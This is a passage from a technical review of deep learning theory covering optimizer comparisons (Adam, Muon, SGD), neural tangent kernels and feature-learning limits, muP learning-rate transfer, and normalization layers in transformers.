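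Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, propose a third explanation, based on curvature. They compared the full set of Hessian eigenvalues in transformers and convolutional image networks, and found nothing that explained why SGD performs differently on the two. They then examined blocks of weights separately, such as the embeddings and the parts of attention. The distribution of curvatures was similar across blocks in convolutional networks but varied greatly in transformers, so one learning rate could not suit every block of a transformer.

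To test this without a transformer, the researchers rescaled the layers of a small network trained on MNIST. SGD fell further behind Adam as they made the layers more different. SGD also did worse than Adam on MLP-Mixer, an image network with dissimilar blocks but no attention. In a pretrained GPT-2 model, the blocks were more alike, and SGD reached a similar loss to Adam during fine-tuning, though more slowly.

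The rescaled network had balanced data, and Kunstner and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had similar blocks, so imbalance and dissimilar blocks can each produce a gap without the other. Both may be cases of SGD using one learning rate for directions of very different scale. In the simplified word problem, the frequencies are also the curvatures.

The two explanations make different predictions for vision transformers, whose blocks differed more than those of any other model Zhang and colleagues measured. They report that SGD does much worse than Adam on ImageNet with this architecture. Kunstner and colleagues found that the two optimizers had similar training performance in this setting until they made the classes imbalanced. Differences in tuning or in the measure of performance could explain the disagreement, so testing the two explanations would require a single experiment that varies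 both block differences and class imbalance with the same tuning.

Adam's correction also depends on how curvature lines up with individual weights. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) reports that Adam does worse than gradient descent on random quadratic problems and improves as the Hessian becomes closer to diagonal. This makes sense because Adam rescales each weight separately, so it cannot correct for steep directions that combine many weights.

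None of these explanations directly accounts for the effect of small batches. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) finds that SGD catches up with Adam on language models as batches shrink, and can overtake it. Marek and colleagues' competitive results with a batch size of one fit this pattern. This may be because noise limits the learning rate when batches are small, so SGD loses less by not adapting to curvature.

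### How much faster is Muon?

Inventors of new optimizers often claim that their methods train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims by comparing eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. The models trained on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per weight.

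The researchers tuned every optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped, and predicted settings for the largest models from those of the smaller ones. They found that many earlier comparisons had used a weak AdamW baseline. Raising only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights.

To measure speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss as a function of the number of training tokens D:

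L(D) = aD^(−b) + c

The speed-up is the number of tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss, divided by the number that optimizer used.

| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Speed-up in the tuned comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | About 1.3 for small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights |
| Soap, another matrix-based optimizer | 1.4 | About 1.3 for small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights |
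| Mars and Cautious, variants of Adam | 2 | Below 1.2 on average |
| Sophia, which estimates curvature | 2 | Not significant below 0.5 billion weights |

No optimizer achieved more than a 1.4-times speedup over AdamW. Extrapolating the fitted trend to 7 billion weights puts Muon slightly behind AdamW, although the experiments stopped far short of that size. Muon was best with less data, but Soap overtook it when models trained on at least eight times the Chinchilla amount.

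Studies disagree about whether the gain declines with model size. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) finds fairly stable gains up to 1.4 billion weights when the hyperparameters follow better scaling rules. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again measures a gain of about 10% for Muon with weight decay at 1.2 billion weights, but 20–30% for a variant that keeps the norm of each weight matrix fixed. At 8 billion weights, this variant finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so this is weak evidence about the trend.

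How an optimizer's advantage changes with model size matters for forecasting because developers extrapolate loss from small models. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that the optimizer can change the exponent of the power law relating loss to model size. An optimizer with a better exponent would gain a larger advantage with each doubling of model size, unlike one that provides only a constant speed-up.

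Saving tokens also does not always save time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained two small language models and two vision transformers from matched initial weights. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data, but AdamW led on language when the researchers counted training time. With their standard implementation of Muon, the optimizer took over half of the training time. Wen and colleagues cite work that brought the overhead of matrix-based optimizers below 10%, so better software would probably remove much of this disadvantage.

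Developers have nevertheless adopted Muon for some of the largest models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among its users. For tuned models of about a billion weights, Muon seems to save roughly 10% to 30% in tokens.

### Do optimizers change what a network learns?

Pascanu and colleagues argue that a network's architecture determines which functions it can represent, while the optimizer helps determine which of those functions training can reach. Their main experiments use Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They expected this to avoid unnecessary changes to the weights and so preserve what the network had already learned.

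Researchers trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. They tuned each optimizer separately and started all of them from the same weights for each of ten seeds. Networks trained with Shampoo retained more of the earlier tasks than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. In another test, a network learned two digits at a time. When trained with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, even at a lower learning rate, whereas with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

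An optimizer can also favour sparse solutions. If an engineer multiplies each weight's update by |θ|^β, where θ is the weight and β > 0, small weights hardly move. At β = 1, a weight of 0.01 moves 100 times less than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Training then tends to leave many weights near zero, which an engineer can delete with little loss of accuracy. Pascanu and colleagues concede that rewriting each weight as a power of another variable has a similar effect. But someone who fine-tunes a finished model can change its optimizer more easily than its architecture.

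These experiments show that the effect exists, but the experiments are tiny, and the researchers describe their examples as closer to thought experiments. Theory gives a clearer reason to expect the effect. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends earlier results on the margin, which measures how decisively a classifier separates its training examples relative to the size of its weights. Gradient descent favours a large margin relative to the ordinary length of the weight vector, while Adam without ε, under a falling learning rate, favours one relative to the largest single weight.

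The difference can change predictions even in a linear classifier with two weights. Suppose every positive training example has features (1, 0.001) and every negative one has features (−1, −0.001). The first kind of margin is largest when the first weight is 1,000 times the second, and the second kind is largest when the weights are equal. Both classifiers label the training data perfectly. But on a new input (1, −2), the first classifier's score is proportional to 1 − 0.002, so it predicts positive, while the second's is proportional to 1 − 2, so it predicts negative. Real training may stop long before the weights reach these limiting ratios.

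Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found a related difference in deep linear networks, where gradient descent learns strong patterns before weak ones. A simplified Muon loses this bias toward simple solutions as it speeds up learning. In their experiments, Muon had trouble finding structure shared by several tasks, and it may be prone to using spurious features, which predict the right answer in training but are unreliable elsewhere. The effect may be weaker with small batches, since *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that small-batch noise restores Muon's simplicity bias.

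Evidence from language models is less consistent. Wen and colleagues found that held-out loss was related to training loss in roughly the same way for every optimizer. For models with 1.2 billion weights trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, average scores on ten tests were 67.15% with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon. These results agree with the nearly uniform loss difference in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, but similar averages can hide differences that appear after further training.

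*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. Larger models needed less data per weight for this reversal. The paper treats fine-tuning as a disturbance of the model's outputs and measures how far the right token's logit is above the wrong ones, relative to the spread of the wrong ones. This ratio is higher for Muon with little data and for AdamW with a lot, which matches the reversal.

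*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) points the other way. It gives these scores for models with 1.2 billion weights and eight times the Chinchilla data, where GSM8k tests mathematics and the other two test programming:

| Pretraining, then fine-tuning | GSM8k | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, then AdamW | 27.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |
| AdamW, then Muon | 26.4% | 17.5% | 28.9% |
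| Muon, then AdamW | 30.8% | 20.7% | 33.3% |
| Muon, then Muon | 33.8% | 23.4% | 36.2% |

Muon pretraining led on every test, and its best score beat AdamW's by more than it had with one-eighth of the data. Li and colleagues' reversal might appear only with still more data or depend on the fine-tuning task. The scores average three fine-tuning seeds, so they don't measure how much a second pretraining run would have changed the results. Muon's lead could also come from a lower pretraining loss, and only a comparison at matched loss would show whether the Muon-trained model had learned something different.

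AISI asks which optimizers make a model more likely to be helpful or deceptive. A brief search for work from 2025 onwards found no experiment that directly compares optimizers on refusals, honesty or deception. The findings about spurious features and forgetting suggest two initial tests. An investigator could give models trained with Adam and Muon the same safety fine-tuning and test whether they refuse harmful requests worded unlike those in the training data. They could then fine-tune the models on an unrelated task with each optimizer and measure how many refusals remain.

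## Finite width and depth

Most experiments on optimizers and learning rates use small networks, in the hope that the results apply to large ones. Much of the theory describes networks of infinite width. Both approaches assume that training settles into a stable pattern as networks grow. Whether it does, and what the pattern is, depends on how the engineer scales the weights and learning rates with width.

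### Two ways to make a network infinitely wide

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n neurons:

f(x) = n^(−p) Σ a_i φ(w_i · x)

Here w_i are the input weights of neuron i, a_i is its output weight, and φ is the nonlinear function. All the weights start at random values of ordinary size, and the exponent p controls how much the network scales down the sum.

At the start of training, the n terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is about √n in size. The output therefore has ordinary size when p = 1/2 and is close to zero when p = 1. During training, the neurons' contributions change in whatever direction reduces the error, so these changes add up instead of cancelling. If each contribution changes by δ, the output changes by n^(1−p) δ. To change the output of a 10,000-neuron network by 1, each contribution has to change by 0.01 when p = 1/2 and by 1 when p = 1. As n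 grows, the change needed from each neuron shrinks to zero when p = 1/2, which gives the kernel regime, but stays the same size when p = 1, which gives feature learning.

A finite network can train either way. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a 200-neuron network is trained to match the output of a three-neuron network. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons' weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights barely changed, although the loss still fell.

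### The neural tangent kernel

If the weights barely move, a network is approximately linear in them:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the list of initial weights and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) measures how similar two inputs x and x′ are to this network:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The kernel is large when a small change of weights that raises the output for x also raises it for x′. Suppose the network trains by gradient flow on the squared error ½Σ(f(x_i) − y_i)², where y_i is the desired output for training input x_i. The chain rule then gives

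df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, x_i)(f(x_i) − y_i)

so each training error changes the prediction for x in proportion to the similarity between x and x_i. Arthur Jacot and co-workers proved in 2018 that K stays fixed during training in the infinite-width limit with p = 1/2. The equation is then linear and has an exact solution. If the initial output is zero, training ends at

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, K is the matrix of similarities among the training inputs, and y lists the desired outputs. This formula is kernel regression, a method much older than deep learning. With a single training example, the prediction for x is y₁ × K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁). If the two similarities are 3 and 4, the network predicts 75% of the training label.

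The result helps answer Breiman's question about why large networks don't overfit badly. An infinitely wide network has infinitely many settings of its weights that fit the data perfectly, but gradient descent picks out one sensible solution. *Opening the black box of deep learning* (Arora, 2021) gives an example from a medical dataset on tumours with only 339 training cases. The infinite network reached 51.5% test accuracy, compared with 48.5% for a random forest, a standard method for small datasets.

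### Comparing real networks with their kernels

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and calculated the predictions of the corresponding infinite networks. One kind is fully connected, so every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. The other two are convolutional and apply the same small filters at every position in the image. One of these also uses pooling, which averages over positions before the final layer. The table gives test accuracy for networks that use the weight scaling of NTK theory.

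| Architecture | One finite network | With weight decay and early stopping | Average of 64 finite networks | Infinite network (NTK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 54.3% | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7% | 75.9% | 71.3% | 66.8% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80.6% | 81.2% | 85.2% | 77.0% |

The infinite fully connected network beat a single finite one by 12 points, but averaging the outputs of 64 finite networks closed the gap. A finite network's predictions vary with its random initial weights, and both averaging and infinite width remove this variation. The most accurate of the three designs used pooling, and in that design even a single finite network beat the infinite-width kernel.

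Whether the kernel beats the finite convolutional network without pooling depends on ordinary training choices. The kernel beat the basic network but lost to one trained with weight decay and early stopping. Lee and colleagues found that weight decay and high learning rates break the correspondence between finite networks and kernels even at large widths. Preprocessing the images differently raised the pooled kernel's accuracy from 77.0% to 83.2%, close to that of finite networks. A difference in accuracy under one set of training and preprocessing choices is therefore weak evidence for or against the kernel idealisation.

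In the kernel limit, sharing filters across positions doesn't change a convolutional network's output unless the network also pools. Consistent with this, when Lee and colleagues shifted the test images further, a wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected network. A narrower network with weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly. A theorist who relied on the kernel limit would wrongly conclude that sharing filters does nothing for the narrower network's accuracy on these off-distribution images.

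In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) compared how quickly models' error falls as the training set grows, because the ranking of two models at any one training-set size can depend on the settings. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m and fitted its test error to n^(−β), where n is the number of training images. They did the same for the infinite network's kernel and for the kernel calculated from the finite network's initial weights.

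| Model | β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Finite network | 0.307 | 9.6 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Kernel of the finite network at the start | 0.185 | 42 times |

The last column follows from 2^(1/β). The network's advantage persisted with a learning rate three times higher or ten times lower, with full-batch training, and without momentum. It also persisted in networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide.

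The network and its initial kernel behaved similarly for about the first 140 mini-batches of training, or half a pass through the data, and then diverged. Diaz-Rodriguez proposed this similarity as the signature of the kernel regime, but it lasted only a small part of the run. When Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran calculated a new kernel from the trained weights and fitted it to the same images, it performed about as well as the network. The network therefore seems to gain its advantage by changing the kernel as it learns. A kernel taken from a network trained on 64,000 images and held fixed improved much more slowly with extra data, so the kernel has to keep adapting as the dataset grows.

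Kernel theory is still useful for some questions about real networks. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, found that the match between a task and the initial kernel can rank tasks by how hard they are for a deep network to learn. But relying on the theory can lead to the wrong design choice. *Is deeper better?* (2020) reports a case in which a network with seven hidden layers beat one with a single hidden layer at small learning rates, where both approach their kernels, but lost to it when each used its best learning rate.

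### The wrong limit, or the wrong idealisation?

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran also varied the width with a fixed training set of 4,000 images. As the network widened, its test error fell and then rose towards the kernel's error. The rise was clearer when they trained networks to tell odd from even house numbers, a task for which they could use layers of up to 4,096 channels. This looks like evidence against the Discretization Hypothesis, which implies that finite size generally makes networks worse.

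Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, had made a similar argument about Bayesian neural networks. An infinitely wide network can't adapt its internal representations to the data because its kernel is fixed, so a finite one can do better. He also showed that adding narrow bottleneck layers to an infinite network restores some of this flexibility.

However, these comparisons use an infinite-width limit in which feature learning disappears. Finite width helps by allowing features to change, but scaling the output by 1/n instead of 1/√n also allows this at infinite width. The comparisons therefore don't refute the hypothesis, and the choice of limit seems to have mattered more in these experiments than finite width itself.

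### Which quantities agree across widths

If the 1/n limit is the right one, real networks scaled in the same way should become more alike as they widen. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and language models in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). They used the widest network they could train as a substitute for an infinitely wide one, and mostly avoided repeating data.

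The networks agreed on far more than the loss:

- The score for the correct answer on individual test examples converged as width increased.
- The inputs to hidden neurons had nearly the same distribution at different widths, even after training had changed that distribution.
- The similarities between examples inside the network also converged, as did the attention patterns of transformers.
- For image classifiers on CIFAR-5m, the sharpness rose to a similar level and then fluctuated around it.

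The sharpness result matters because the kernel limit predicts almost no progressive sharpening. A theorist who uses the feature-learning limit can model the edge of stability while still treating the width as infinite.

The width needed for agreement depended on the task. A width of 128 was enough for a full pass through CIFAR-5m, and about 512 was nearly enough for four passes through ImageNet. A transformer making one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, needed a width of about 4,000. Engineers use networks of all these widths. On the harder tasks, narrow networks matched the wide ones early in training and then fell behind, the narrowest first.

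Averaging many narrow networks did not remove this deficit. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues therefore distinguished the variance caused by random initial weights, which averaging removes, from a bias that all narrow networks share. They traced the bias in a simple network in the kernel regime, where the error divides into components that shrink at different speeds. Narrowing the network hardly changed these speeds but put more of the task in the slow components. Kernels calculated from trained image classifiers showed the same pattern.

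They also fitted the final training loss on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 to

L(N) = C N^(−β) + D

where N is the width and D is the estimated loss at infinite width. The fit was excellent, which suggests that a limit exists. But the exponent β differed between tasks and was well away from 1, the value predicted by theories that treat finite width as a small correction. Those theories may describe networks early in training, but they do not give the right correction later on.

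Repeated data weakened the agreement further. On a dataset with half the labels wrong, averages of narrower networks sometimes beat averages of wider ones. This is an exception to the rule that wider is better, but it doesn't show that finite width helps in general, because it occurred under heavy overfitting, where early stopping or another safeguard might help just as much.

### Transferring a learning rate to a larger model

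Greg Yang and Edward Hu turned the feature-learning limit into practical scaling rules for every layer of a deep network, called the *maximal update parameterization* (μP). Each setting is a constant times a power of the width, such as η = η₀ × width^c for the learning rate. The powers are chosen so that the rate at which features change during training stays steady as the width increases.

For a hidden layer trained with Adam, the power for the learning rate is −1. Adam changes each weight by about η regardless of the size of its gradient. A hidden neuron adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the weight changes tend to line up with the inputs, so one update can change the sum by about nη times the typical input. Keeping nη constant therefore keeps this change constant. If an engineer finds that 0.01 works best at a width of 256, the rate for a width of 4,096 is

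0.01 × 256/4,096 = 0.000625

With inputs of size 1, an update can change the sum by at most 2.56 at either width. Leaving the rate at 0.01 would raise this maximum to 41 in the wider network. The rule does not apply to the first layer, because the number of inputs there does not grow with the width.

In 2022 Yang and co-workers used μP to tune small models and transfer the settings to large ones. Simon and colleagues reproduce a test with transformers of different widths trained on WikiText-2. The best learning rate fell as the models widened under standard scaling, but the best value of the constant η₀ stayed nearly the same under μP. An engineer can therefore tune η₀ on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

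The theory alone doesn't explain why this works at modest widths, because a limit guarantees only that the best settings eventually stop changing, perhaps at widths too large to train. Simon and colleagues cite a partial explanation from work by Ghosh and co-workers (2025) and others. Under μP, a small set of spectral statistics, which summarise eigenvalues or singular values, settles quickly as width grows and approximately determines the best hyperparameters. The loss can keep improving with width after these statistics have settled. The results on sharpness fit this account, since sharpness limits the learning rate and converged at moderate widths on CIFAR-5m.

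### Is weight decay responsible for transfer?

Kosson and co-workers challenged the standard explanation in 2025 by arguing that weight decay does much of the work. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. AdamW changes each weight by about η per step and also shrinks it by a fraction ηλ, where λ is the weight-decay setting. If successive changes point in unrelated directions, the typical size w of a weight settles where growth and shrinkage balance:

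w² ≈ (1 − ηλ)² w² + η², so w ≈ √(η/2λ)

Each update then changes a weight by a fraction η/w ≈ √(2ηλ) of its size. This fraction depends only on ηλ, not on the initial weights.

With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01 at a width of 256, the change is about 4.5% per step. At a width of 4,096, the μP learning rate is 16 times lower, so the change falls to 1.1% if λ stays at 0.1. Raising λ to 1.6 keeps ηλ constant and returns the change to 4.5%.

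μP requires the smaller change at the start of training. Initial weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n and updates in proportion to 1/n, so the fractional change has to be four times smaller when the network is 16 times wider. With ηλ held constant, weight decay gradually cancels this difference over about 1/(ηλ) = 1,000 steps. If the best learning rate still transfers in such a run, the μP rule can explain the agreement only in the early part of training.

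Equal fractional changes to the weights could be the right target later in training. μP assumes that updates align with a layer's inputs but that the initial weights do not. Trained weights are largely a sum of past updates, so they may align with the inputs too. In that case, a given fractional change in the weights would produce the same fractional change in the activations at every width.

An ablation could distinguish between the two explanations. An investigator would train models with and without the 1/n rule for the learning rate, in each case either holding λ constant or adjusting it to keep ηλ constant, and find the best learning rate at several widths for each of the four combinations. If weight decay is mainly responsible, adjusting λ should matter more for transfer than the 1/n rule, except in early training. The result should matter to anyone who treats successful transfer as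 evidence for the infinite-width theory, though perhaps not to an engineer who only wants a good learning rate.

### Infinite depth

Transformers are residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. To keep the total finite as the number of layers L grows, a theorist has to scale down each layer's contribution. Simon and colleagues describe two limits. Multiplying each contribution by 1/L makes the total change smoothly from layer to layer, while multiplying by 1/√L makes it vary like a random walk.

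The two limits also differ in how much each layer learns. Suppose a network has 100 layers and training changes all their outputs in the same direction. With a factor of 1/L = 1/100, each layer's output has to change by 1 to change the total by 1. With a factor of 1/√L = 1/10, a change of 0.1 per layer is enough. In the 1/√L limit, each layer therefore needs to change less as the network deepens, much as each neuron does in the kernel regime as the network widens.

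This is a reason to prefer 1/L for anyone who wants every layer to learn features. Dey and co-workers (2025) provide evidence that the choice changes the solution a transformer reaches. Experimenters who vary depth should state the scaling, because two studies of "deeper networks" may be approaching different limits. In networks without residual connections, the result can also depend on the ratio of depth to width, so taking the width to infinity first may remove the effect under study.

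### Does the Discretization Hypothesis survive?

A qualified form of the hypothesis has survived its main tests for width, but there is much less evidence for depth. Networks that learn features become more alike and usually improve as they widen, and this happens at widths that engineers use. Finite networks outperform kernels, but this doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because an infinite network can learn features too. However, a theorist has to choose the right limit, and nobody has a general formula for how far a real network is from it late in training.

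A more serious doubt about large language models is that Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues held the training time fixed while they increased the width, whereas developers usually train larger models on more data. At a fixed depth, the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so under the Chinchilla rule, doubling the width means training on about four times as many tokens. Wider models stay close to the infinite-width limit for longer, but longer training moves them away from it. If the second effect is stronger, larger models will end up further from the limit than small ones. Simon and colleagues suggest that theorists may need limits in which data and model size grow together.

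This also affects how much investigators can learn from small models. The result of a comparison at one small width may be due to the network's narrowness, and averaging over seeds will not correct for that. It is safer to use μP, repeat the experiment at three or more widths, and check whether the effect changes less with each increase. Investigators should do this twice, first with the same number of training tokens at every width and then with the number growing with width as it would in real runs. If the effect is stable across widths when the number of tokens is fixed but changes when it grows, extrapolating to a large model requires a trend in both width and training length.

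## Normalization layers

Researchers have studied normalization layers by removing them, replacing them, or undoing part of what they do. They have found that a network may need normalization during training but hardly need it afterwards.

### What each kind averages over

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, write the common kinds as a single formula:

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

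Here x is one activation, μ and σ² are a mean and a variance, and ε again prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, which let it restore any scale and offset. The methods differ in which activations they use to compute μ and σ². In the table, x_btc is feature c of token t in example b, and there are B examples, T tokens per example and C features per token.

| Method | Averages over | μ | σ² |
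|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | All tokens in the mini-batch, separately for each feature | Σ_b,t x_btc / BT | Σ_b,t (x_btc − μ)² / BT |
| Layer normalization | All features, separately for each token | Σ_c x_btc / C | Σ_c (x_btc − μ)² / C |
| RMS normalization | All features, separately for each token | 0 | Σ_c x_btc² / C |

For images, positions in the picture take the place of tokens.

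Suppose a token has four features with values 2, 4, 4 and 10. Their mean is 5, and their variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 25)/4 = 9. With γ = 1, β = 0 and a negligible ε, layer normalization subtracts 5 and divides by 3, which gives −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. RMS normalization divides the original values by their root mean square, √34, which gives 0.34, 0.69, 0.69 and 1.71. Multiplying all four inputs by ten would leave both results unchanged.

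Changing one input to layer normalization changes every output. If the 10 becomes 22, the outputs become −0.74, −0.49, −0.49 and 1.72. The last input has more than doubled, but its output has risen only from 1.67 to 1.72.

Under batch normalization, the output for one example depends on the other examples in its mini-batch. In a fully connected network with a batch of one, every activation equals its own mean, so the output is β whatever the input. After training, engineers replace the mini-batch statistics with fixed averages. Batch normalization then becomes a linear function, which they can merge into a neighbouring layer. They can't do this with layer normalization, because σ differs between tokens.

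These differences partly explain why the methods suit different settings, a question AISI raises. Layer normalization works the same way in training and in use, whatever the batch. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weaker results of batch normalization in language models to differences between the distributions in training and in use.

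### Testing the input-shift hypothesis

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed the input-shift explanation mentioned earlier. They argued that each layer has to keep readjusting because the layers before it are changing, a problem they named *internal covariate shift*. With batch normalization, an image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer steps. But the method also allowed much higher learning rates, so the speed-up did not show that the explanation was right.

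Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this explanation by restoring the shifts, which should remove the benefit if the explanation is right. They trained VGG image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and added random noise after each normalization layer. At every step, the noise moved each unit's average by up to 0.5 and multiplied its spread by a factor between 1 and 1.25, with slight extra variation between examples.

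The noisy network's distributions were less stable than those of a network without normalization, yet it trained almost as well as the network with ordinary batch normalization and much better than the unnormalized one. This is strong evidence against the original explanation.

They also tried a definition of shift based on gradients. For each layer, they compared the gradient before and after updating all the earlier layers. A large difference means that those updates made the layer's original gradient out of date. Batch normalization often increased this difference. The contrast was clearest in a 25-layer linear network with full-batch training, where the unnormalized version had almost no shift but performed far worse than the normalized one.

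The experiments do not rule out a related idea, that batch normalization may help a network tolerate shifting inputs. Such shifts can do harm, since the same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all. An average factor of 1.125 per layer could compound to about 3.2 after ten layers in an unnormalized network, whereas in a normalized network the next normalization layer removes most of the change before it accumulates. Santurkar and colleagues left residual networks out of the study because residual connections seem to provide some of the same benefits.

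### Rival explanations of batch normalization

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so that a gradient remains a good guide over a longer step. When they moved along the gradient from points in training, the gradient changed far less in the normalized network, by close to two orders of magnitude early on. They also proved a bound for one feature of one layer, with m examples in the mini-batch:

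‖∇L̂‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) [‖∇L‖² − (1/m)(Σ∇L)² − (1/m)(∇L · ŷ)²]

The gradients are with respect to the layer's m outputs before normalization. L̂ is the loss with batch normalization, L is the loss without it, and ŷ is the list of normalized outputs. The first subtracted term is the part of the gradient that would shift all m outputs together, and the second is the part that would stretch them. Batch normalization cancels both kinds of change, so neither affects the loss. The bound guarantees a smaller gradient if γ is no larger than σ.

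Other ways of normalizing, such as dividing by the largest absolute value, smoothed the loss and helped training about as much as batch normalization, although they produced larger distribution shifts than no normalization. This fits the smoothness explanation, but the study did not vary smoothness on its own, so that explanation has been tested less directly than the hypothesis it replaced.

In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) attributed most of the technique's benefit to the higher learning rates it allows. Their 110-layer residual network normally trains at a rate of 0.1 for 165 passes through CIFAR-10. Without batch normalization, it needed a rate of 0.0001 and about 2,400 passes, and was less accurate. They then trained the normalized network at 0.0001 too, and its advantage in test accuracy disappeared. Retuning the learning rate for each network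 would have hidden this, because the normalized network would have gone back to a higher rate.

Bjorck and colleagues traced the limit on the learning rate to activations that grow from layer to layer. During an update that made training diverge, activations in late layers were orders of magnitude larger than in early ones. A single normalization layer at the end of the network allowed learning rates up to 0.03 and gave 90.1% accuracy, about two-thirds of the full improvement.

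Soham De and Sam Smith disputed the emphasis on learning rates in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020). They found that with small batches, the best learning rates were similar with and without batch normalization and far below the highest stable rate, so being able to use a higher rate did not help. They argued instead that batch normalization makes each residual block pass its input on almost unchanged. This is compatible with the exploding activations that Bjorck and colleagues saw, since a block that barely changes its input cannot make activations grow much.

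*Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) analyzes how batch normalization reduces the effect of an excessive learning rate, and the same idea applies to layer normalization. Doubling all the weights that feed a normalization layer leaves its output unchanged but halves the gradient, so a step changes the weights by a quarter as much relative to their size. Because the gradient is at right angles to the weight vector, each step of plain gradient descent also makes that vector longer. An excessive learning rate therefore makes the weights grow, which makes later steps smaller relative to the weights.

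These accounts overlap and could all be partly right. In *Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization*, Wei, Stokes and Schwab (2019) connect two of them by calculating how much batch normalization flattens the loss and deriving the highest learning rate at which training converges. Their experiments supported the predicted rate. Leaving batch normalization out of a theoretical model clearly matters for choosing a learning rate, even though researchers have not agreed on its main benefit.

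### Where the layer goes in a transformer

A transformer layer contains an attention step and a feed-forward step, each of which adds its output F to the running total x. The original design normalizes after the addition (Post-LN), while many later ones normalize the input to F instead (Pre-LN):

Post-LN: x → LN(x + F(x))

Pre-LN: x → x + F(LN(x))

Pre-LN transformers also normalize once more before the final prediction.

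The order affects the gradients at the start of training. As a rough calculation, suppose 64 steps each add an independent contribution of size 1. In the Pre-LN design, the total grows to a size of about √64 = 8, and the final normalization divides by it. This shrinks a change in the last step's output to an eighth of its size before it reaches the prediction. In the Post-LN design, the total has size 1 before the last addition and about 1.4 after it, at any depth, so the same change has almost six times as much effect.

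Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, proved for a simplified transformer that Post-LN starts with large gradients near the output, which makes a high initial learning rate unstable. They trained a Post-LN model to translate German into English and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. With Adam and a warmup of 4,000 steps, the model scored about 34, but without warmup it scored 8.45. With 500 steps of warmup, it scored 31.16 at one learning rate but only 2.77 at twice that rate. Pre-LN models trained without warmup reached comparable results on two translation tasks and on pretraining the language model BERT.

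A theory of warmup that ignores where the normalization layer is placed could therefore be wrong about whether warmup is needed. Placement may also affect the finished model, because *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) reports that Post-LN, if it converges, usually performs better than Pre-LN.

### Training without normalization

Zhu and colleagues plotted the outputs of layer normalization against its inputs in trained transformers. In the deeper layers, the points formed an S-shaped curve. The points for any single token lie on a straight line, but the line is flatter for tokens with widely spread activations, and together the lines make the S. About 99% of the points lay in the nearly straight middle of the curve. The rest were extreme values that the layer had compressed, as it did to the 22 in the example above.

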